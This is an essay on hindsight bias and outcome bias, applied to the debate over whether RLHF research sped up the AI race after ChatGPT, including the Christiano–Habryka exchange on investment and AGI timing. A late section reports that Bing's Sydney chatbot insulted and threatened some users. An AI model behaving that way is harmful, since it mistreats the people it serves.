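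Expertise in a subject like AI strategy may not protect against hindsight bias. Experts can explain a result quickly, and they may mistake the ease of explaining it for evidence that they could have predicted it. Roese and Vohs hypothesize that expertise improves people's memory of their predictions but also strengthens their feeling that they knew the outcome all along. They think expertise helps where people get clear and frequent feedback, as chess players and weather forecasters do, but not where feedback is sparse and ambiguous, as it is for judges and political experts. People who forecast how AI research will affect the world belong with the political experts, because events like the release of ChatGPT are too rare to give them practice.

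### What reduces it

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, and neither does telling them to disregard the outcome. When Fischhoff's students tried to answer as though they did not know the outcome, the bias fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2.

Making people explain how things could have gone differently works better. In the 1977 experiments on scientific results, the bias shrank when participants had to consider how the research could have turned out otherwise. Roese and Vohs describe a similar test on clinicians by Hal Arkes and colleagues in 1988. The clinicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury or Alzheimer's disease, had proved correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been correct. That group showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Researchers have had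 similar results with auditors, political analysts and people making legal judgements.

Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards. A person who works from the exit to the entrance does not notice where someone going the other way could have got lost. Explaining how a different outcome could have happened may help because it makes a person start at the entrance and look at the wrong turns.

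Considering alternative outcomes can backfire when people overdo it. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker published experiments on this in 2002, and related studies followed. According to Roese and Vohs, people who had to produce two explanations for an alternative outcome showed less hindsight bias than people who had to produce ten. Producing ten is hard, and people took the difficulty as a sign that the alternative had never been likely. When people had to explain what really occurred, having to find ten explanations made the event seem less predictable than having to find two. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives.

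A critic following this advice could write down two ways in which RLHF might have existed without setting off a race. People might have tried ChatGPT for a week, noticed that it made up facts and lost interest. Or OpenAI might have kept the method inside paid services for programmers, so that the public never heard of it. A defender who thinks the race was coming anyway needs the exercise just as much, and would have to explain how the race could have been avoided or much delayed, perhaps because no company wanted to be first to release a chatbot that makes things up. Neither should compile a long list. The exercise shows only that other outcomes were possible, not that any of them was likely.

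### From students to researchers who were there

No participant in these experiments was in a position like Christiano's or Habryka's. The students in 1975 read about strangers in a distant war, spent twenty or thirty minutes on it and had nothing at stake. The people who argue about RLHF have worked in the field for years, know one another, and remember conversations that nobody wrote down. Some of those memories are evidence of what people knew at the time. The students had no such private knowledge, so their results are no reason to ignore the memories of people who were there.

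In other respects the laboratory results may understate the problem. Hindsight bias grows with delay, and the argument about RLHF has lasted for years. The participants also keep writing about it. In studies from the dissertation *I knew it all along*, writers with more hindsight bias wrote more distorted accounts, and reading a distorted account could increase the reader's own bias. Researchers have also found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles. Someone who joined the AI safety field after 2022 may have learned its history entirely from people who knew the outcome, and so may have a sense of what was foreseeable without having any predictions of their own to misremember.

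Experimenters can measure hindsight bias because they can recruit people who don't know the outcome, but nobody can now assemble a group of AI researchers who have never heard of ChatGPT. The nearest substitute is what researchers wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A written prediction only helps if somebody rereads it, as Ngo did with his old vote. The Nixon students had written down numerical predictions, but they were about as biased as students who had never made any and only guessed what they would have predicted.

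The findings are also averages. About a quarter of the Nixon students did not show the usual distortion for events they thought had happened. So the research can't establish that a particular person who says "I warned them" is misremembering, but it is a reason to ask for the dated message.

The outcome is less clear in the AI case than in the experiments. Readers of the Gurkha passage were told one ending and judged how likely it had been. People who look back on RLHF know that a race followed ChatGPT, but how much RLHF contributed to it is still in dispute. Someone may therefore believe both that a race was likely and that RLHF was likely to cause one. The experiments with known endings bear directly on the first belief, but evidence on the second is thinner and consists mainly of findings about people settling on a single cause.

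## What does a bad outcome show about the decision that led to it?

Two people can agree about how likely an outcome was and still disagree about the decision that led to it. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. Hindsight bias would lead someone to think the risk must have been higher than 8%, while outcome bias would lead them to think worse of the recommendation even if they accept the 8%. Both biases can affect the same judgment. A critic of RLHF may overestimate how likely a race was in 2020, and then judge the researchers more harshly for taking that inflated risk than if no race had happened.

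### One decision with two endings

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by telling people the odds. In one of its stories, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. Twenty students, reminded to judge the thinking behind the decision, rated such decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although nothing else in the story had changed.

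Each student rated both versions, which were spread out among fifteen cases, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, across seven matched pairs of cases, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but those four still rated the successful decisions 0.29 to 1.43 points higher.

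Students might have suspected that the doctor knew more than the story told them. Another experiment avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can know more than the odds. Forty students rated a man's choice between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, the average was 15.1 if the students learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won, so the result of the option he passed up also affected their ratings.

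In the RLHF dispute, nobody can observe what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently, so critics and defenders each have to imagine a world without RLHF. If people treat an imagined result as the students treated a real one, a critic who pictures a slower and calmer 2023 will think worse of the 2017 choice for that reason alone.

Baron and Hershey thought outcomes might affect how people judge decisions partly by drawing attention to certain arguments. For example, a death on the operating table could make the risk of death seem a stronger objection to operating. They found some support for this when they asked students how much each argument mattered, but only for some kinds of decision, so it can't be the whole explanation. Some students treated luck as a personal quality, and one wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

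In the last experiment, a good outcome made people trust the worse reasoner. The 111 participants imagined a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card drawn was red. The ordinary deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the mystery deck. In one version the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a black card than after a red one, since a red card suggests that the mystery deck has more red cards. But of the 29 participants who read that the student had won on the first draw, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

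### Do people think the outcome should count?

These were small groups of students, but the result has held up in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart story to 692 people online, and this time each person saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was larger when the doctor had decided (d = 1.10) than when the patient had (d = 0.77). Both effects are well above the average d of .39 for hindsight bias, though they come from a single story that may be unusually striking.

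Neither study included people who learned no outcome, so we can't tell from them whether success improves a decision's reputation, failure damages it, or both. Someone who admires the early RLHF researchers because their method worked so well may be making the same mistake as someone who condemns them because of the AI race.

The larger study also raises a doubt about the word "bias". Of the 705 people who finished the survey, only 44 said that the outcome should not count. They showed the effect too, with averages of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death, so they failed to meet their own standard. But most of the others thought it was right to consider the outcome, so they were applying a standard that Baron and Hershey reject rather than failing to meet their own.

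Baron and Hershey defend their standard by arguing that information that arrives after a decision could not have improved it, unless the decider was clairvoyant. That seems right if the purpose is to learn how to decide. A researcher choosing a project today can imitate how someone weighed the evidence in 2017, but can't imitate knowing in advance that ChatGPT would be released in November 2022. The argument is weaker if the purpose is to decide who should make amends, which many people may have in mind when they say that an outcome matters.

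Experience doesn't remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient, some temporarily and some permanently. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except for the severity of the injury, and showed each reviewer only one version without revealing the purpose of the study. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

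Those reviewers are more like the people who argue about RLHF than students are, because they were specialists judging colleagues by their own sense of reasonable practice. But the study is harder to interpret than the experiments with gambles. The reviewers rated care from a summary, not from stated odds, so the injury may have changed their view of how dangerous the treatment had been as well as their opinion of the doctor. An experienced reviewer who reads about a permanent injury might also reasonably wonder what the summary left out.

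### Blame and luck

Philosophers call a similar puzzle moral luck, a topic Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s. In one example, two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs into the road in front of one of them, who can't stop in time and kills the child. The other gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver far more, even though both were equally careless and neither could control where the child would be. Most people also believe that nobody is to blame for what they can't control. These two beliefs are hard to reconcile, but giving up either feels wrong.

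We could blame the two drivers equally and attribute any urge to blame one more to outcome bias, but Baron and Hershey make part of the case for letting the result count. They think it generally makes sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse, because it is usually hard to find out what a person knew, and severe harm is a clue that the person was careless. Even when a court knows what the person knew, a rule based on consequences may set a clearer precedent for others. This is why they asked students about the quality of the thinking and avoided the word "responsibility".

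That reply justifies a practice of punishment, but it doesn't show that the unlucky driver drove any worse than the lucky one, which is the point of Nagel's puzzle. A more direct reply separates blame from what a person owes afterwards. Both drivers made the same mistake, but only the one who killed the child owes a family an honest account and whatever help he can give.

Something similar may hold for researchers. Suppose two people each published a safety method in 2018 with the same hopes and the same warnings, and one method was later used in ChatGPT while the other was never used. If the choices were equally good, it would be unfair to call only one of them reckless. But it would be natural to ask more of the person whose method went into ChatGPT, such as a frank public explanation. Ngo asks for much the same in *What just happened?*. Rather than have a central body pass judgement, he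 wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and to consider researchers' willingness to have them when deciding whom to work for or fund.

Ngo is also confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. People make this kind of inference too easily from a single result. In a study by Baron and Hershey, 29 students predicted doctors' future competence on a 100-point scale. Their predictions were about 3.4 points higher after good outcomes than after bad ones, even though hospital staff had carried out the procedures and the students knew everything the doctors did.

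A pattern across several decisions is a stronger basis for judgment than one result, and Ngo offers several cases. Besides RLHF, he mentions the scaling up of GPT-3, the WebGPT project that led to ChatGPT, and safety advocates in Washington who worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. The pattern is evidence about the people who made these decisions if the cases are sound and he has also counted the ones that went the other way.

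### When the outcome is evidence

Participants in the outcome-bias experiments had all the information they needed to judge the decision without knowing its result. People who judge real decisions almost never do, so for them a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision. Wittlin makes this point about trials in *Hindsight Evidence*, and Baron and Hershey accept it too. They think someone who knows only that a space-shuttle accident happened can reasonably start by assuming that somebody decided badly.

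The philosopher Brian Hedden goes much further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), arguing that hindsight bias is often rational. He defines it as being more confident that the earlier evidence supported an outcome once one knows it happened.

His simpler reason is that the judge may not know all the evidence. Suppose a train derails on a dangerous stretch of track, and a juror has to decide how likely a derailment looked beforehand. An employee who has worked on the line for years has seen things that a short briefing can't convey. Evidence usually points towards the truth, so the derailment is some reason to think that what the employee saw was alarming.

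The other reason applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because he may be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone with data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the statistical formula. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. He has no idea which is right, so he puts the chance at a half. If he then learns that one exposed person did get the cancer, he should be almost certain that 0.999 was the right answer, although his original data haven't changed.

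### How far an outcome should move a judge

The same reasoning gives a rough measure of how much learning the outcome should change a judge's estimate. Suppose a judge is estimating how likely RLHF was to succeed commercially, given the evidence available at the time. She hasn't read that evidence closely, and she thinks it equally likely that it supported a 60% chance or a 10% chance, so her average estimate is 35%. Then she learns that RLHF succeeded.

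Success was six times as likely if the real chance was 60% than if it was 10%. Out of 200 such cases, 100 would have a 60% chance and produce 60 successes, and 100 would have a 10% chance and produce ten. So 60 of the 70 successes, or about 86%, would come from the first group. Her new average is 86% of 60% plus 14% of 10%, which is about 53%.

| What the judge has learned | Weight on the 60% figure | Weight on the 10% figure | Average |
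|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| RLHF succeeded | 86% | 14% | 53% |
| RLHF failed | 31% | 69% | 25% |

This judge is therefore justified in raising her estimate from 35% to 53%, but not to 75%. The table has a row for failure because the reasoning has to work in both directions. A critic who says the method's success shows how promising it looked should also accept that, if ChatGPT had flopped, this would have shown that the method had looked less promising.

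How far a judge should shift her estimate depends on how unsure she was. After a success, she should increase the weight on each candidate figure in proportion to its size, so her new average is the average of the squared figures divided by the average of the figures. For 60% and 10%, that is 0.185 divided by 0.35, or about 53%, up from 35%. If her candidates had been 40% and 30%, the average would also have started at 35%, but success would have raised it by less than one point.

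Once someone has read the evidence and made an estimate from it, the outcome adds no information about the decision. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards. Drawing a red card from an unfamiliar deck is a reason to think the deck has many red cards, but drawing one from an ordinary deck and putting it back gives no new information about the deck, because everyone already knows the mix.

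This lets us ask whether the rise from 34% to 57% in the Gurkha experiment, among readers who learned that the British had won, was too large to be justified. If a reader thought two figures for the chance of a British victory were equally likely to be right, the rise would be justified only if those figures were about 6% and 62%. The reader would need to have almost no idea whether a 150-word passage made a British victory very unlikely or more likely than not. A student who knew nothing about the war might be that unsure, but that is a lot of doubt to assume for the typical reader.

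### What the outcome says about insiders

Sanchirico (2003), a law professor, critiques the way legal scholars use research on hindsight in *Finding Error*. He says a judge may use an outcome to infer what other people knew when those people may have been in a position to know the chance of such events and may now be unable or unwilling to say fully what they knew. He cites the example of police searches, where finding contraband is some evidence that the officers had good grounds for suspicion, including small signs that are hard to put into a written summary.

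Both conditions can hold for people at OpenAI, though to different degrees at different dates. In the autumn of 2022, staff could see how an unreleased chatbot behaved and how colleagues reacted to it. Outsiders could not see this, and memories of such things fade or become more favorable with time. ChatGPT's success is therefore some evidence that what the staff saw was promising. In 2017, by contrast, the results with simulated robots were in a published paper, and the one private result that Christiano has described, his prototype on a small language model, seemed unpromising to him, so the success of 2022 is a much weaker guide to what he had reason to expect then.

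An outcome is also evidence about RLHF only to the extent that RLHF helped cause it. If a chatbot trained on written examples alone would have succeeded just as well, then ChatGPT would have succeeded whether or not RLHF was promising, so its success would not be evidence either way. A critic who cites ChatGPT's success to show that RLHF was obviously promising therefore has to establish separately that RLHF made the difference.

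### One's own memory

Sanchirico thinks the defence of hindsight applies only to judging other people. If someone asks what you yourself would have thought without knowing the outcome, he considers it irrational to use the outcome in your answer.

The essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, which builds on Hedden's argument, takes the opposite view. Its example is Joe Biden's disastrous 2024 debate, after which many pundits said they had long worried about his age. Most people don't know exactly how confident they were in the past. If they trust their own judgement, they should think their earlier beliefs were more likely to lean towards the truth than away from it. Learning that Biden was too old to campaign well should then raise their estimate of how worried they had been, just as it would raise their estimate of how worried a sensible friend had been.

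Mathematically, if a person tends to give higher probabilities to true claims, learning that a claim is true should raise his estimate of the probability he once gave it, but not otherwise. According to the essay, raising the estimate is a mistake when he knows exactly what he thought, for instance because the chances were objective, as with a coin toss, or when he has no reason to trust his earlier judgement.

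The disagreement with Sanchirico is partly about which question is being asked. The outcome can reasonably help someone recall an opinion they held in 2020, because their evidence about that opinion is incomplete. But someone imagining how things would look without knowing the outcome should ignore it. People who argue about RLHF try to do both, often in the same sentence.

Neither view helps anyone who recorded their judgement at the time. A researcher who wrote down a 30% chance in 2020 should not revise that figure after learning what happened. Ngo's old vote against the post he now agrees with is this sort of record, and it remains a vote against however much he trusts his past judgement.

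### Objections to Hedden

One objection is that psychologists already knew this. Baron and Hershey's 1988 paper separates what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows and what both knew. Its experiments remove the first category, so the outcome can't serve as evidence about it. The students who judged the gambling story knew the exact odds, so Hedden's argument doesn't justify their rating a choice higher because the man had won, and it doesn't undermine the finding of outcome bias.

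Hindsight experiments are harder to defend against him, because participants have to work out the odds for themselves and may be unsure of them. The Gurkha experiment is even somewhat unfair, since most of its endings were false. Readers could reasonably treat the ending as a clue to what the passage supported, but the experimenter had planted that clue. So the experiment shows that readers used the ending, but not that they were foolish to do so.

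Another objection is that a perfectly rational person would always see what a body of evidence supports, just as she would see that a valid proof was valid, so the outcome could teach her nothing about it. Hedden answers with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. Someone proves a theorem correctly and then learns that her coffee contained a drug that causes subtle, unnoticed reasoning mistakes in 99% of people. Even a flawless reasoner should not assume that she is in the unaffected 1%. Hedden admits that this doesn't settle the matter. But he adds that if only a perfect reasoner can do without hindsight, then using it is a sensible response to being imperfect. Since actual people don't reason perfectly, this reply is enough for disputes among them.

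Hedden acknowledges that people may shift further than the evidence justifies, or shift because they want a tidy ending or to protect their self-esteem. His argument therefore shows that some shift is usually right, but not that people shift by the right amount.

He concludes that asking people why the opposite might have happened may make their judgements worse. That could be true of a juror who will never learn what the railway employee saw, but it is less convincing for RLHF. Someone judging RLHF can read the 2017 paper and what people wrote about language models in 2020, and the more they read, the less they can learn from the outcome.

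Nobody can now read those documents without knowing what happened. A judge who reads them today probably gives more weight to the passages that point towards ChatGPT, as Fischhoff's readers gave more weight to facts that fitted the ending. If she arrives at 50% this way and then raises the figure because RLHF succeeded, she has counted the success twice. It is safer to write down which passages support the figure and ask whether they would look important to somebody who expected ChatGPT to fail.

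### The methods nobody argues about

People argue about RLHF because it ended up in the product that set off a boom, but so far the judge has treated it as if it had been picked at random. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. Similarly, people don't write long posts about whether the inventors of a forgotten safety method should have foreseen that it would be forgotten.

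Ngo describes three other methods, proposed around 2018, for supervising AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to check directly. None of the three is widely known for starting an AI race. Christiano's was iterated amplification, which builds a stronger system by combining many copies of one trained to imitate people. Irving's was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people evaluate harder work. According to Ngo, alignment researchers talked about iterated amplification far more than about the other two.

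Leaving such cases out can change the answer a good deal. Suppose the judge who is choosing between 60% and 10% is asking about safety methods in general. If she looks only at RLHF, she sees one success and puts 86% weight on the higher figure. If she also counts three methods that had the same chance but no commercial success, that weight falls to about 35%, and her average estimate falls from 53% to about 27%, which is below the 35% average she started with.

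Critics could fairly object to the calculation's assumption that all four methods had the same chance. RLHF was a working technique that people had tried on real models, while the others were largely ideas on paper, so any commercial use would come from RLHF first. If that is right, the other three methods provide little evidence about RLHF, and the judge should compare it with other techniques that people had built.

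Ngo makes a related argument that the early RLHF work on language models looks almost exactly like the work "a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing". But a prescient person knows the future, so the comparison shows only that the work fits what happened later, which everyone agrees on. To judge what the researchers intended, or what they should have foreseen, it would be better to compare them with an ordinary capabilities researcher of 2018 who didn't know what was coming. If such a person would have ignored human feedback as too expensive, as Christiano says most researchers he talked to did before 2017, the RLHF team looks less like a capabilities team in disguise.

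Selection also affects Ngo's argument about character. His list consists of occasions when safety-minded people pushed AI forward. To tell whether they tend to do the opposite of what they intend, we would need to know how many other projects they took on and how many of those slowed AI down, made it safer or had no effect. Ngo concentrated on alignment researchers because he thinks they care more about their effect on the world than any other group of similar size, which is a reason to expect more of them but doesn't make his list complete.

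Benefits are also harder to see than harms in this case. ChatGPT's release and Google's announcement of a rival both have dates, but if training with human feedback kept a chatbot from doing something terrible, there was no event to record.

The hardest cases to count are ideas that researchers kept to themselves. Someone who thought of a way to make language models more capable in 2019, but told nobody because it might speed up the race, left no paper for critics to find. The public record therefore makes the safety field look less cautious than it was, by an unknown amount. It may also omit cases where withholding an idea kept the race from speeding up.

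People are more willing to mention an idea they withheld after someone else has published something similar, because they no longer have a reason to keep it secret and the story is interesting. If nobody else has found the idea, its owner still has a reason to say nothing. The withheld ideas that become known will therefore tend to be ones that others discovered anyway, which makes it look as if keeping quiet made no difference. A defender who argues from these cases that RLHF was inevitable is relying on a sample biased toward that conclusion.

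Ngo describes a long document that Amodei wrote around 2018 but never released. It argued for what Amodei called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that AI would become more capable mainly through more computing power. Ngo thinks the closest public equivalents are Richard Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson" and a post on scaling by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. The idea became public anyway, but we can't tell whether keeping the document private made a difference, because nobody can rerun those years with it published. Ngo also doesn't say why Amodei kept it private. Publishing it might have convinced a rival laboratory to build larger models a year sooner. People might also have ignored it, since Ngo recalls that almost nobody at DeepMind shared such views in 2019.

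## Did RLHF research cause the race, and which way does hindsight push the answer?

Nobody can observe how the years before ChatGPT would have gone without RLHF, but Christiano and Habryka have tried to quantify the difference it made. Their argument began in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, in the comments under Christiano's post about the impact of his research. Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", and Habryka replied that he was very confused by this.

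Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, by setting Google and Microsoft against each other and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with most of that, because he thought it was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also didn't think somebody else was bound to have done the same. He said no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the year and a half since GPT-3 (it was closer to two and a half years). He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

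Christiano answered that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary people, whereas its earlier models were tools for programmers, and it had made ChatGPT easy for anyone to use. People had also failed to notice how good language models already were, so the surprise came all at once. He thought a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also thought people would have realized what language models could do anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

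They disagreed about how much ChatGPT sped up the race and how much of that effect came from RLHF, but they ended up much closer on the first question.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano first took the $10 billion as a claim about OpenAI and thought it far too high. In the same comment he asked how much money went into AI in a year and how much that amount varied. Habryka had meant the whole field, and he answered with a chain of guesses:

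1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside firms such as Google and Microsoft.
2. That total varies by about half from year to year.
3. About half of the variation depends on which products take off, which makes $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be between 8% and 20% of what products explain.

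He thought this was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far, and said that even 40% wouldn't seem totally crazy.

Once he saw the total, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree, since $10 billion is only 2% to 5% of it. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress were exactly proportional to spending, 2% to 5% more money for a year would produce one to two and a half extra weeks of progress. Christiano expected extra money to buy less progress than existing spending, partly because skilled people are scarce, so his one-year estimate is lower. Overall, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

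Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, so he weighted it three to five times as heavily. Applied to Christiano's one or two weeks, that gives three to ten weeks. The rest of his estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously, and from his expectation that the new money would raise total investment and not just replace other spending.

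None of these inputs was measured. Habryka said he had guessed his multiplier more or less at random. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated. He argued that if four big companies each spent $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 AI workers and their equipment, but their entire workforces were only about 100,000 to 200,000 people. His own guess was $50 billion for the big companies combined. That smaller total would make ChatGPT's share larger, since $10 billion is nearly 7% of $150 billion ($100 billion for new companies and $50 billion for the big ones).

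Even so, the critic's own estimate is that ChatGPT as a whole brought AGI forward by at most about four months. Anyone who says safety research started the race probably has a bigger effect in mind. The timing of AGI may also be the wrong thing to measure. Habryka worried more that ChatGPT had drawn in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the leading laboratories, and that regulation would be harder to pass once both had committed themselves. Christiano also suspected that the number of people entering the field mattered more than the date. Neither put a figure on these effects.

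When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. That was fair, because the user count is evidence of how large the effect was, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the effect had been easier to predict. He also wrote that he'd had "some decent probability" on such growth but had not expected anything so radical. Nobody can check the remembered probability, but his admission of surprise is more convincing because hindsight usually makes people forget that they were surprised.

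### When the credit adds up to more than the total

Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. He asked how much GPT-3, the transformer, Microsoft's money and Google's caution should be credited with if ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion. He said these causes together could explain 100% of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%", and that Habryka's method would assign them far more than 100%.

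Later in the thread he corrected himself in Habryka's favour. Suppose 100 unrelated events each push a year's investment up or down by $10 billion. If they all pushed the same way, investment would move by $1 trillion, but some push up and others push down. Unrelated effects combine by their squares, so the typical total movement is the square root of 100 × 10², which is $100 billion. Each event can therefore explain just 1% of the variance and still move investment by $10 billion, a tenth of the typical total movement.

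Habryka agreed that he had been thinking of the maths a bit wrong. His $10 billion was 8% to 20% of the movement he attributed to products, but if that movement is the typical spread, ChatGPT explains only the square of that share, or 0.6% to 4%, of the variance. This made his claim more modest than either man had first assumed.

The calculation works only if the events are unrelated, and those that led to ChatGPT were not. Another commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each founder then gets credit for everything the company achieved, so their separate contributions add up to twice the total. Similarly, if ChatGPT needed GPT-3.5 (the improved pretrained model that came after GPT-3), Microsoft's money and a good training method, it would not have existed if any one of them had been missing.

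A long list of other contributors, like the one Christiano gave, therefore doesn't show that RLHF made little difference. Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, that wouldn't make RLHF's inventors responsible for most of the race, because the same argument would make the transformer's inventors responsible for most of it too.

### RLHF and its nearest substitute

Habryka's comparison with GPT-3 doesn't show how much worse ChatGPT would have been with supervised fine-tuning alone, because GPT-3 was a weaker pretrained model with no fine-tuning. Two models that OpenAI sold to programmers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, come close to a fair comparison. Both were versions of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI trained 002 with supervised fine-tuning and used RLHF for 003, which it released only days before ChatGPT.

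Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between 002 and 003, and others in the discussion mostly agreed. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, found a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another tested 002 and 003 on trivia questions and found 003 a bit better. One dissenter had run small Turing tests on 002 and was unimpressed, but he thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

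The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available for each model, so some of 003's advantage may come from better data. And OpenAI's supervised training for 002 included the model's own answers that human reviewers had rated highest, so both models were trained on people's judgements of outputs. Some researchers call that a kind of reinforcement learning. If "RLHF" covers any training on people's ratings, then 002 and 003 are both RLHF models, and comparing them gives no evidence about a chatbot trained only on written examples. If it means a reward model plus reinforcement learning, the method in the 2017 paper, then the comparison suggests that this method added little to ordinary answers.

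Ngo relies on a more famous result in *What just happened?*, where he quotes OpenAI's announcement that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from a GPT-3 with 175 billion. He adds in square brackets that the larger model had been trained with supervised fine-tuning. If that were right, it would nearly settle the dispute, since RLHF's advantage over its closest substitute would have outweighed a more than hundredfold difference in size.

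The headline comparison in the InstructGPT paper is with GPT-3 as it came out of pretraining. The paper's main chart scores the other models against a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, which may be why some readers take that model to be the headline comparison. Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt did better, supervised fine-tuning did better still, and RLHF did best. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a good prompt 71% of the time. So the paper shows that RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning, but part of the improvement on GPT-3 came from cheaper methods.

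Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks the InstructGPT result is probably overfitted to the labellers, the people OpenAI paid to compare answers. RLHF trains a model to produce what those people prefer, so asking them which model they prefer gives RLHF an advantage. The InstructGPT team partly checked this by asking labellers who had supplied no training data, and they preferred its answers about as often as the labellers who had. But the new labellers were still OpenAI's contractors, and they may have wanted different things from members of the public trying a free chatbot. Ngo finds Barnes's point plausible but doesn't think it changes much.

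### What Bing's chatbot shows

Ngo's other evidence is the chatbot, code-named Sydney, that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023. It insulted and threatened some users. *What just happened?* presents Sydney as a chatbot trained without RLHF, and so as a sign that RLHF made ChatGPT pleasant to use.

In 2023, this account of Sydney's training was only a guess, which Habryka took from Gwern. Habryka wrote that "if Gwern's story here is correct", RLHF was the difference between a product that could make money and one that could not. Ngo now states the guess as fact. Microsoft said in March 2023 that the new Bing ran on a version of GPT-4, so Sydney and ChatGPT were probably built on different pretrained models.

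Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. One pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a dialogue model Google had in early 2022, did not, even though both were trained without RLHF. Habryka found this explanation plausible but doubted it, and offered to bet that with more supervised training and no RLHF, Sydney would still have much worse failures than ChatGPT.

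The Sydney episode supports one good argument that RLHF mattered. The comparisons of 002 and 003 concern typical answers, whereas a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst ones. One commenter said that a small difference in accuracy on a fixed set of questions may be weak evidence of how a model behaves when internet users try to make it misbehave. Another guessed that RLHF was only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers but considerably better at preventing bad ones. If so, RLHF may have mattered because it made OpenAI willing to release ChatGPT at all. Nobody in the exchange had data on this, and Christiano thought the bigger problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker.

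The Sydney case also counts against Habryka, though. If Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, then a large company was willing to release a chatbot without it. But Sydney came after ChatGPT's success, which had probably made Microsoft bolder, so it doesn't prove that Microsoft would have released one first.

### Why RLHF looks like the cause

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also credits RLHF. *What just happened?* quotes him on Sparrow, the chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF under Irving. Hassabis had thought the method would not work, because just using reinforcement learning seemed too easy, but he concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His memory of being wrong deserves some weight, since hindsight usually makes people remember having been right. But he was comparing Sparrow with "raw networks", which he found dull to talk to, and not with a network after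 supervised fine-tuning.

Habryka compared ChatGPT with GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known result compares InstructGPT with GPT-3, and Hassabis compared Sparrow with untuned models. All three comparisons show that fine-tuning matters a great deal, but none separates the effect of RLHF from that of cheaper fine-tuning.

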